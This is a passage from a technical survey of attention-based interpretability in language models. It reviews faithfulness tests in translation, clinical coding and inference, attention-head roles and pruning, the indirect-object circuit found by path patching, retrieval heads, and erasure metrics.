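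In the layer that aligned words best, 60.6% of the errors followed a few patterns in which a translated word had its largest weight on the end-of-sentence marker or the final punctuation mark. But the value vector of the end-of-sentence marker was close to zero in every head, so even a large weight on it added little to the attention output.

The decoder adds the output of this attention layer to its own representation of the translation so far. Suppose a source word has the value vector (2, 1) and the end marker has (0, 0). If the word gets a weight of 0.9 and the marker 0.1, the layer adds (1.8, 0.9). With the weights reversed, it adds only (0.2, 0.1), and the next word depends mostly on the English already written. A dark square on the end marker therefore means the decoder took little from the source at that step.

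This makes sense for a word like "gentlemen" after "ladies and", which can be predicted with little help from the German. To check, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little noise to the source words, and separately to the translation so far, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. For "gentlemen", the translation so far had a large influence. Across the test set, more than half the attention weight was on the final tokens for 49% of adpositions (mostly prepositions), compared with 12% of verbs and 7% of numerals. Prepositions are often predictable from the preceding English words, while numerals rarely are.

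Their title nevertheless claims too much when it adds that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". They showed the match between attention and the noise test on a single sentence, and did not test whether changing the attention weights changed the translation. The near-zero value vectors are good evidence that attention regulates how much the decoder takes from the source, but not that the weights on the other tokens correctly identify which source words mattered.

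Part of the apparent misalignment comes from how researchers label the heatmap. At each step, the decoder reads the previous English word and predicts the next one, and attention in the early layers tends to match the word it has just read. Pairing the weights with that word gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, against 47.7% with the predicted word, so a heatmap from an early layer may be off by one row. Ignoring the final tokens and taking the largest remaining weight lowered these rates to 23.5% and 39.3%. The model therefore still gives some weight to the relevant source words when it attends mainly to the end of the sentence.

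### Stress tests in translation

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, did change the weights. They reject word alignments as a test of faithfulness because an explanation should be faithful when the model translates wrongly, too. They ran three stress tests on LSTM models with a single attention layer, changing the weights for each output word:

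- setting the largest weight to zero
- making all the weights equal
- shuffling the weights, so that the largest one always moves to another source word

An output word passes a test if altering the attention weights makes the model produce a different word. The shuffling test is lenient because it shuffles the weights several times, and a word passes if any shuffle changes it. The faithfulness score is the share of output words that pass all three tests.

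They also trained models to do better on these tests. If y is the correct translation, ŷ is the word the model originally produced, and α′ₖ are the weights changed by test k, the loss is

loss = −log p(y | x) + Σₖ λₖ log p(ŷ | x, α′ₖ)

The first term is the usual translation loss. The second penalises the model for still giving ŷ a high probability after the attention weights have changed. The researchers capped the reward for lowering that probability once it fell to about 0.08, because pushing it closer to zero interfered with training. Models trained with the new loss from the start learned poorly, so the researchers trained them normally before switching to it.

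The table shows the percentage of words that passed in Czech-to-English translation, separately for function words and content words (such as nouns and verbs).

| | Largest weight zeroed | Equal weights | Shuffled weights | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, usual loss | 83 | 90 | 94 | 78 |
| Content words, new loss | 91 | 99 | 98 | 89 |
| Function words, usual loss | 46 | 48 | 64 | 33 |
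| Function words, new loss | 83 | 98 | 98 | 82 |

German-to-English models gave similar results. In an earlier study, *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the same researchers found that models with altered attention still produced 68% of the function words and 21% of the content words.

The difference between word types fits what Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in a transformer. With the usual loss, 84% of numerals passed in German-to-English translation but only 13% of particles, which the decoder can probably guess from its own output. The LSTM's heatmap shows this less clearly than the transformer's because its weights must add up to 1, so some source words look important even when the decoder barely uses the source. The transformer instead puts the weight on a token with almost no content.

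The new loss improved translation slightly, raising BLEU from 19.7 to 20.4 for Czech and from 24.9 to 25.2 for German. Training on the test itself only partly explains the higher faithfulness scores. A model trained only against shuffled weights also did much better on the equal-weights test, where the share of Czech function words that passed rose from 48% to 97%.

However, the loss trains the model to depend on the attention layer, and a model can depend on weights that highlight the wrong word. The tests can't detect this because they measure whether the output changed, not what the highlighted word contributed. The new models also don't show that the original heatmaps were faithful. They are better suited to a developer who can retrain a system than to someone trying to explain an existing one.

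Moradi and colleagues also tried making attention more concentrated, which many people would find easier to read. Penalising spread-out weights roughly halved their average entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is distributed. But the share of content words that passed all the tests fell from 78% to 73% in Czech and stayed at 76% in German, so a heatmap that looks more decisive may not be more faithful.

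### Summarisation has no obvious alignment

A sentence in a summary may condense several passages, and two good summaries of the same article may draw on different ones. Summarisation therefore has no equivalent of a word alignment to compare the attention weights with. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) focuses on the task partly for this reason, and warns that published heatmaps are typically cherry-picked.

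In *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) found that some transformer heads specialise in syntactically or semantically distinct parts of the input. Specialisation alone does not show how far the model relies on the attention it has learned, and they also proposed a way to evaluate this.

Support is easier to define when a generated text answers a specific question. *Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) used attention to select evidence from clinical notes for answers to patients' questions. The best method combined attention with clustering, so its improvement in factuality can't be credited to attention alone.

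### Evidence for diagnosis codes

Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A coding model predicts which codes apply to a discharge summary. Medical text was an exception in Jain and Wallace's experiments, where positive diabetes predictions were sensitive to shuffled attention weights. Explanations are also useful in coding because a coder reviewing a suggested code has to find the supporting text among thousands of words.

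In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues built a model that learns a separate query for every code, so the same document has one heatmap for hypertension and another for diabetes. A physician judged how informative the highlighted snippets were, alongside snippets chosen by three other methods. As *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* points out, the physician rated a simple method based on word similarity as more informative than attention. Word similarity doesn't involve the coding model's reasoning, so a physician's approval is not evidence of faithfulness.

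Later studies could use *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 302 hospital admissions in which professional coders marked the text that justified each code. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (2024), Edin, Borgholt and colleagues compared several explanation methods with these annotations. Their model was a transformer pre-trained on medical text, with an attention layer on top that had separate weights for each code. They trained ten copies in the ordinary way, and ten more whose attention they also trained to match the annotated evidence.

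The table shows how well each method's highlighted tokens matched the annotations (F1), and how often the method highlighted nothing because every score was below its threshold. Gradient times input here measures the size of a token's influence but not its sign. Edin and colleagues introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies the gradient-times-input score by the attention weight.

| Method | F1, ordinary model | F1, trained on evidence | Nothing highlighted, ordinary model |
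|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6% | 42.2% | 21.1% |
| Gradient times input | 31.6% | 32.0% | 9.5% |
| AttInGrad | 41.5% | 43.0% | 3.0% |

So attention was more plausible than gradients in the ordinary model, although it often highlighted nothing. Training on the evidence raised attention's F1 by 5.6 points but barely changed the score for gradients. If the training had led the model to rely more on the evidence, both should have improved. Edin and colleagues suspect that it mainly corrected the heatmap and left the model's reasoning largely unchanged. This is a serious problem for plausibility scores, because a developer can improve them without changing what the model relies on.

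Two erasure tests measured faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction weakens without the highlighted tokens, and should be high. Sufficiency is how much it weakens with only those tokens, and should be low. Attention did worse than AttInGrad on both tests. Its sufficiency scores were especially poor, which suggests that the model also needed tokens with little attention.

Much of the trouble came from tokens without letters or digits, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks. They make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test documents but only 5.8% of those in the annotated evidence. The ten copies of the ordinary model differed widely in how often these tokens were among the five with the most attention. Copies that attended to them more had lower F1 (a correlation of −0.89) and lower comprehensiveness (−0.86). Removing these tokens from the heatmaps raised the F1 of attention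 from 36.5% to 40.2%.

Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text in the hidden states of these tokens. Training doesn't penalise where the information is stored, so the location can vary from one trained copy of the model to the next. If so, transformers share a problem with recurrent networks. The heatmap may correctly show that the classifier used a bracket's hidden state, but a medical coder learns nothing from looking at the bracket.

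### How reliable is the annotated evidence?

An F1 of about 40% may understate how useful these explanations are, because *MDACE* leaves out some valid evidence. If a summary mentions hypertension several times, the coder may have marked only the first mention. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) examined the cases in which the model's highlighted tokens had no overlap with the annotations. Two of the researchers compared the wording and judged that the tokens and annotations meant the same thing in about half of these cases, although they had only basic medical knowledge and did not look at the context.

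Beckh and colleagues found that the best model highlighted at least one annotated token in roughly 80% of cases, which is probably enough to direct a coder to the right part of the document. Exact matches were much rarer. These explanations came from AttInGrad and a model trained on the evidence, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary attention.

The coders' annotations also varied. One team marked enough evidence to justify each code, while another marked all the evidence it could find. In theory, the first team's evidence should be part of the second's. Among 331 codes that both teams assigned to the same documents, this was true for only 55. A method that perfectly reproduced one team's choices could therefore score poorly against the other's.

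Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, created a dataset with fuller annotations. Medical professionals marked an average of 36 passages in each of 150 discharge summaries, compared with 14 in *MDACE*. Li and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the most attention as the explanation for a code. Across three coding models and four ways of counting matches, F1 ranged from 0.1% to 8.8%. When they asked Google's Gemini 2 Flash, a general language model, to find evidence for a given code, it scored between 21.6% and 37.3%.

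The choice of 200 tokens accounts for part of this gap. Based on the reported averages, a code has about 13 annotated tokens in a document. If a model highlights all 13 and 187 others, its F1 for exact token matches is only about 12%. But the gap remains when the explanation is shorter. In a later experiment on the 50 most common codes, the transformer model's 50-token explanations still had an F1 below 10% for exact token matches, compared with 29.4% for Gemini.

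Gemini's higher scores don't make its answers better explanations of the coding model. Gemini received the code and searched for supporting text, so it might find excellent evidence for a code that the coding model had assigned for a bad reason. Its scores depend partly on how well its output matches the annotators' habits. When Li and colleagues added annotated examples for hypertension to the prompt, Gemini's F1 for exact token matches on that code rose from 27.0% to 53.8%.

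The same study shows that an implausible explanation can contain much of the information needed for a prediction. When the transformer received only the 200 tokens with the most attention, between 11% and 16% of the text, its precision fell by 10% on the common codes and 25% on the full set. Medical professionals had not marked most of these tokens.

### Human highlights in inference

The e-SNLI dataset adds human highlights to the premise-and-hypothesis pairs of SNLI. Annotators marked the words that explained the label, about 18% of all words. They were asked to focus on "non-obvious elements" and to leave out parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats. The highlights therefore reflect a particular idea of a good explanation, and a model might reasonably use the repeated words as well.

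*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* compares these highlights with attention between two LSTM encoders, where each sentence supplies the query for the other. The comparison covers only pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the premise. The study also tests a simple rule that needs no trained inference model. The rule adds up the similarity between a word and the words of the other sentence, ignoring common words such as "the".

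The simple rule matched the human highlights better than attention did. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the highlights, while attention often gave more weight to determiners and punctuation than to nouns, verbs and adjectives. For the premise "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar", paired with the hypothesis "Two women are at a bar", the model's heatmap highlighted "the".

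This is good evidence that the heatmaps are implausible, but they could still be faithful. The hidden state for "the" may hold information about the words before it, as in the clinical models. SNLI also contains accidental clues. Words about animals and the outdoors are more common in hypotheses that follow from their premises, so a model can partly guess the label from the hypothesis alone. A faithful heatmap of a model that did this would highlight the clues, and people who didn't know about them would find it unconvincing.

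The classifier in this study receives the final hidden state of each encoder as well as the weighted sums, so it may rely little on attention. If so, training would do less to make the weights sensible. An intervention is needed to tell whether the model relies little on attention or depends heavily on a few odd-looking tokens.

### Eye movements during reading

Eye tracking records where people look while they read, without asking them which words were important. Sood and colleagues use it to study machine reading comprehension in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020). Citing earlier research on reading, they assume that eye fixations, attention and comprehension are strongly related.

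That research also shows why fixations are a doubtful standard for explanations. People look longer at rare words, at points where they must combine information from important clauses, and at the ends of sentences, where they draw inferences. A long fixation may therefore mean that a word was hard to process, even if it had little to do with the answer. For example, a reader might look longer at a rare surname in a story when the question is about a place.

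*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compares eye-tracking values with additive attention in sentiment classification and concludes that both focus on the important words in a sentence. This makes the heatmaps more plausible, but a model can still use those words differently from a reader. Agreement with eye fixations is also weaker support than agreement with medical coders, who marked passages specifically as reasons for a code.

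## Can attention heads explain how a model performs a task?

To find out what a head does for a task, researchers first look for a pattern in its attention over many texts, by averaging the weights or counting where the largest one falls. They then check whether the pattern matches a known relation. Finally, they remove or alter the head to see whether the model depends on it. Much of the early work skipped this last step.

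### Heads that follow grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, the head's prediction is the other word that gets the most attention. They compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of Wall Street Journal sentences. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each grammatical relation.

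| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for direct objects is right more than twice as often as a rule that picks the word at a fixed distance, so its attention must depend on more than distance. For a noun that modifies another noun, always picking the next word works just as well as the best head, so that head's 70.4% accuracy is almost no evidence that it tracks grammar.

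Clark and colleagues also trained a small parser that combined the attention weights of all the heads with ordinary word vectors. It found the correct grammatical parent of 77% of words. A version that replaced attention with the distance between words reached 58%, and one that used attention from a BERT with mostly random parameters reached 30%. BERT's attention therefore contains a lot of grammatical information, which comes from pre-training.

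None of this shows that BERT needs these heads to classify a review. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they wanted to understand what the model had learned "rather than explaining model predictions".

### A good match can have a trivial cause

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. For each head, they computed the share of its attention that connects grammatically related words:

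alignment = Σ αᵢⱼ dep(i, j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, and dep(i, j) is 1 if the two words are grammatically related and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all pairs of tokens in all the sentences.

The head whose attention aligns most closely with grammatical relations has an alignment of 0.42, but it just attends to the previous token. Vig and Belinkov measured how much each head's weights vary with the content of the text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this head scored 0.004. In their sentences, 42% of neighbouring tokens are grammatically related, so any head that always attends to the previous token would get the same alignment.

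Averages also depend on what the researchers leave out. Vig and Belinkov found that, on average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, and over 97% in some heads. They excluded this attention because the first token seemed to receive it by default when nothing else was relevant.

Even a very specific attention pattern only suggests what a head does. One head in GPT-2's last layer attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". Vig and Belinkov think this head probably helps the model predict the state or country that comes next. This is a sensible guess, but they didn't remove the head to see whether these predictions got worse.

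### What happens when heads are removed?

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In an English-to-French transformer, they set the output of one encoder head at a time to zero. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for four of those the score went up.

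To remove many heads at once, they first needed to rank them. They multiplied each head's output by a variable ξ, normally equal to 1, and estimated how strongly the model's loss L reacts to a small change in it:

importance = E |∂L / ∂ξ|

E is an average over many texts, and the absolute value stops positive and negative effects from cancelling out. Michel and colleagues removed the least important heads first. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in a BERT trained for natural language inference before performance noticeably suffered, but it fell sharply after that. Some layers also depend on several heads. Keeping only the best head in the last layer that links decoder to encoder lowered the translation model's BLEU score of 36 by 13.6 points.

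In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed a much larger share of the heads but let the model adapt. They first sorted the heads of translation encoders by their patterns. In positional heads, the largest weight falls on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads beat a fixed-distance rule by at least 10% on some grammatical relation. One head in the first layer tended to point to the rarest words in the sentence.

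They then gave each head a gate that could switch it off, and trained the model further with a penalty on open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ Σᵢ P(gate i is open)

A larger λ closes more gates. The table compares the results of the two studies.

| Model | Heads removed | Further training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, all attention (Michel and colleagues) | about 20% | No | Not noticeable |
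| BERT on inference (Michel and colleagues) | about 40% | No | Not noticeable |
| English–Russian encoder, WMT texts (Voita and colleagues) | 38 of 48 | Yes | 0.15 BLEU |
| English–Russian encoder, subtitles (Voita and colleagues) | 44 of 48 | Yes | 0.25 BLEU |
| English–Russian, all attention, WMT texts (Voita and colleagues) | 86 of 144 | Yes | 0.24 BLEU |

Heads with a recognisable role tended to be pruned last. When only 17 encoder heads were left, they still covered every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. This is better evidence than an attention pattern alone, because nothing in the training favoured interpretable heads.

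However, as pruning removed heads, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The pruned model therefore shows which roles are useful for translation, but not exactly what each head did in the original model.

A more recent theoretical study, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), suggests why so many heads are dispensable. In its simplified setting, the model has to learn a known number of hidden features, and roughly one head per feature is enough. That number isn't known for real language tasks. A head's role may also depend on the input, as *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) notes in its summary of recent causal work.

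### Attending to a position is not the same as gathering its word

Even when a head matters, its heatmap can mislead readers about which words it draws on, because heads beyond the first layer attend to hidden states that already mix several words. Suppose the hidden state for "film" in "a dull film" is 60% "dull", 30% "film" and 10% "a". A head that puts all its weight on "film" then gets more information from "dull" than from "film".

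Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how large this effect is on 1,800 inference examples. They used gradients to estimate how much each vector xᵢ contributes to a head's output o:

contributionᵢ = ‖∂o / ∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂o / ∂xₖ‖

They first took xᵢ to be the hidden states that enter the head. For 90% of the heads, these contributions had a mean correlation of more than 0.85 with the attention weights. This is expected, because attention is the only step inside a head that combines tokens.

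They then took xᵢ to be the original word vectors. After four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median correlation was below 0.25. A heatmap from a late layer therefore describes well which hidden states a head uses, but it is a poor guide to which words the head draws information from.

Averaging over a dataset doesn't remove the problem. In BERT's early layers, heads mostly attend to earlier tokens, and in its later layers mostly to later ones. But the contributions of the original words are spread much more evenly on both sides, because the hidden states of later tokens already contain information about earlier words. So the attention pattern doesn't mean that the later layers mainly collect information about what comes next in the text.

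Attention to the separator token, which BERT receives at the end of each text, is harder to interpret. The separator gets more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Clark and colleagues argue that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. The head for direct objects, for example, mostly attends to the separator when the current word isn't a noun. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator also had very little effect on BERT's loss. Pascual and colleagues found instead that the separator's hidden state stores general information about the text, which heads collect by attending to it.

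These findings are compatible. The contributions always add up to 1, so they show where a head's output comes from but not whether that output is large enough to affect the prediction. The separator could hold a little information about every word and still have almost no influence on it.

### A causal case: finding the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the smallest GPT-2 continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model could find it by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and producing the other.

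They generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

The model ranked the correct name above the other name in 99.3% of prompts, but this figure ignores every other word the model could have predicted. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task.

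#### How patching works

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces part of the model's computation with values from a different prompt. For each original prompt, they wrote a comparison prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". No name occurs twice here, so there is no single right answer. They then tested each head as follows:

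1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, replacing one head's output with the one saved from the comparison prompt.
3. Let this change reach the final scores directly, while keeping all other heads as they were.
4. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

If the logit difference drops a lot, the head was supplying information that the model needs to tell the two names apart.

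#### From the output back to the input

Patching three heads near the end of the model caused a large drop. These heads gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59 at the point where the model predicts the next word. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, called them name movers, and ran two further tests.

First, they found that the more attention these heads gave to a name, the more strongly their output raised that name's score (the correlation was above 0.81). Second, they calculated what each of these heads would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

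Patching two other heads made the logit difference larger instead. These heads attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Their heatmaps would look like evidence for "Mary", although the heads made that answer less likely. The two kinds of head differ in what they write after attending, which attention weights don't show.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. After they patched all four, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference fell. The attention pattern was therefore part of how the model reached its answer.

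These four heads mostly attend to the second "John". They pass on both the name and the position of the first "John", and the position matters more. They don't need to attend to the first "John" directly, because still earlier heads have stored its position in the hidden state of the second. This is the problem that Pascual and colleagues describe, in a case where researchers know what the hidden state contains.

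Some of the earlier heads are induction heads, but in this task they seem to supply a position instead of copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. A role that researchers have established for a head on one kind of text may not hold on another.

#### How complete is the account?

The final set of connected components, called a circuit, has 26 heads in seven groups. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over the comparison prompts. They used averages instead of zeros because later layers may rely on a head's normal level of output. With only the circuit intact, the model kept 87% of the logit difference.

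The account also led to a correct prediction about errors. If the model detects a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

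Unexpectedly, removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads began moving the name to the output. These backup heads do not normally do this.

A head's direct effect can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a head directly adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds nothing until the first is removed, when it adds 2.8. Removing the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. Michel and colleagues' finding that most heads can be removed one at a time therefore doesn't show that these heads had no direct effect.

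The circuit failed the hardest test, which checked whether it was complete. If it were, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a targeted search found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

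Wang and colleagues also didn't investigate what the layers between the attention layers contribute, although the model can't do the task without them. When they looked briefly at the next larger GPT-2, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names. The circuit is strong evidence about how one small model handles one type of sentence.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

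Later work looks for heads that play a role in processing much longer inputs. In the standard test, the model is asked a question whose answer appears only in a short passage, called the needle, hidden in a long irrelevant text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) used such tests to identify retrieval heads, which seem to copy the answer from wherever it appears.

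*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which is about optimising these heads to improve long-context models, explains how the detection works. At each step of the answer, a head counts as retrieving a token if the model produces that token, the head's largest weight is on it, and it lies inside the needle. The head's score is the share of the needle that it retrieves, averaged over many tests:

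retrieval score = average of |tokens retrieved by the head ∩ needle| / |needle|

If the needle has ten tokens and the head points to the right one for six of them, its score on that test is 0.6.

This is a stricter criterion than a match with grammar because it connects attention to the model's output, but it is still a correlation. Several heads could attend to the right token while only one of them passes it on, and negative name movers show that a head can even make the model less likely to output the word it attends to.

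The 2024 study gives two reasons to take the role of retrieval heads seriously. Models derived from the same base model, for example by training it on longer texts or for chat, use the same retrieval heads. The study also argues that some context-compression methods make models less factual because they remove these heads. These methods change other things too, so patching or removing only the heads is a cleaner test.

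### Why does a head attend where it does?

Wang and colleagues identified which earlier heads steer the name movers, but they didn't fully explain the attention patterns of those earlier heads. In later work on this problem at Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through features, which are directions in a model's hidden states that represent recognisable properties of the text (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

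The idea follows from how a head computes its scores. If a query is the sum of contributions qᵢ from the features of one token, and a key is the sum of contributions kⱼ from the features of another, then their dot product is

e = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so the terms show which pairs raised or lowered the score. In a made-up example, suppose the last token in the "Mary and John" sentence has the features "a name comes next" and "John occurred twice". The first interacts with "is a name" and adds 3 to the scores of both names. The second interacts with "is John" and subtracts 4 from the score of "John". "Mary" then scores 3 and "John" −1, which gives attention weights of 0.98 and 0.02 if there are no other tokens. Without the second feature, both names would get 0.5.

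Kamath and colleagues add this information to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features active on a prompt lead to the model's output. Earlier graphs treated attention weights as fixed, so they could show what information moved between tokens but not why. If the features miss part of a hidden state, however, the breakdown into pairs leaves part of the score unexplained.

### Raising attention in every head at once

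Dangal and Shakya had much less success when they changed attention across whole models. They added a constant δ to the score of every function word before softmax:

αⱼ = softmax(eⱼ + δ) if token j is a function word, and softmax(eⱼ) otherwise

The experiment that raised attention by 16% to 24%, with null or mixed effects on behaviour, applied the same δ, up to 2, in all heads and layers. The mixed case was OPT-1.3B, which improved by 2.8 percentage points at a distance of 15 tokens and got 1.5 points worse at 40 tokens.

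In OPT-1.3B, the average weight on a function word rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, a gain of less than 0.2% of the total attention. Dangal and Shakya verified this rise only at a distance of five tokens. They acknowledge that at 40 to 90 tokens, the first token's large share of attention might have absorbed the change.

Their experiment and Wang and colleagues' experiment both include the smallest GPT-2, and the results don't conflict. Patching changed how a few heads attended to particular names in a task that depends on those names. The added constant affected every head, whether or not its role involved function words, so helpful changes in some heads could easily have cancelled out harmful changes in others.

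Dangal and Shakya also conclude that the rate at which average attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their data support this conclusion less well. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. The models ranked the right name above three distractors in 10%, 59% and 84% of trials respectively, so the model whose attention fell least did best. Three models are far too few to establish a link, and GPT-2 is only about a tenth the size of the other two, but the comparison isn't evidence against a link either.

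### Is it possible to intervene on attention alone?

Grimsley and colleagues raise a philosophical objection that would apply to all of these experiments. They rely on James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which a cause is something one can change to change the effect. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that other relevant causes stay fixed. They argue that attention can't meet this condition because its weights depend on everything the earlier layers computed, and a researcher who changes only the weights leaves those variables out. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour.

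They aimed this argument at Jain and Wallace and at Serrano and Smith. But Jain and Wallace held the hidden states fixed when they shuffled the weights, which in their models isolated the effect of the weights on the output. Their experiments could not show how the original words had produced the hidden states.

Patching is a more direct answer. Researchers can read and overwrite every intermediate value in a neural network, which is rarely possible in other sciences. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) therefore treats a network's computation graph as its full causal graph. In path patching, Wang and colleagues changed one head's contribution along a chosen route and kept the other heads fixed, much as Woodward's account requires. They changed the name movers' attention through the queries that normally determine it, rather than by writing in arbitrary weights.

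The objection is still partly right. Attention weights alone don't show what a head does, since name movers and negative name movers have similar weights but opposite effects. The result of patching also depends on the comparison prompt. A prompt with three other names removes the information about which name occurs twice, but still indicates that a name should come next. Patching with such a prompt would therefore miss a head that only signals that the next word is a name.

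Grimsley and colleagues also argue that explanation fails when more variables interact than a person can follow. A person can still follow a diagram of 26 heads, but the diagram covers only one type of sentence in a model with 144 heads, and it is incomplete even for that type. The same interventions could in principle be run on a much larger model, but patching doesn't ensure that people could understand the resulting diagram.

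## How do the choice of metric and the averaging affect the verdict?

Researchers have reached opposite verdicts on attention partly because their tests rest on different ideas of what makes an explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests in the literature back to three assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
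- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Jain and Wallace relied on the second assumption when they looked for different explanations of the same decision on one input. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the first when they compared whole models that make the same predictions. Erasure tests rely on the third. The two sides could therefore accept each other's results and still disagree about how to interpret them.

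None of these assumptions always holds. Two classifiers can reach the same label from different words, and in "the film was not good" the effect of "not" depends on "good". Since almost any explanation fails on some input, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, either for a model and task or for a region of the input space, such as a group of similar texts or even a single text. An average over a dataset can measure how faithful a method is for a task, but someone reading one heatmap needs to know whether it is faithful for that text.

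### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common erasure metrics come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j for the text x, and let r be the highlighted tokens:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

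As in the tests on clinical coding, a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rate the same correct explanation differently. Suppose a model gives "terrible plot and lame jokes" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and the heatmap highlights "terrible". The probability is 0.90 without that word and 0.92 with that word alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.05, which is poor because "lame" can replace "terrible", while sufficiency is 0.03, which is good. Now suppose "the film was not good" gets a probability of 0.90, and the heatmap highlights "not". The probability is 0.10 without "not" and 0.55 with "not" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80, which is excellent, while sufficiency is 0.35, which is mediocre because "not" means little without "good".

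A heatmap scores every token, so the researcher also has to decide how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The table shows their scores for a model that puts an LSTM and an attention layer on top of BERT. It leaves out the two datasets with the longest texts, where they used a weaker model that classified poorly.

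| Dataset | Comp., attention | Comp., gradient | Comp., random | Suff., attention | Suff., gradient | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading questions) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
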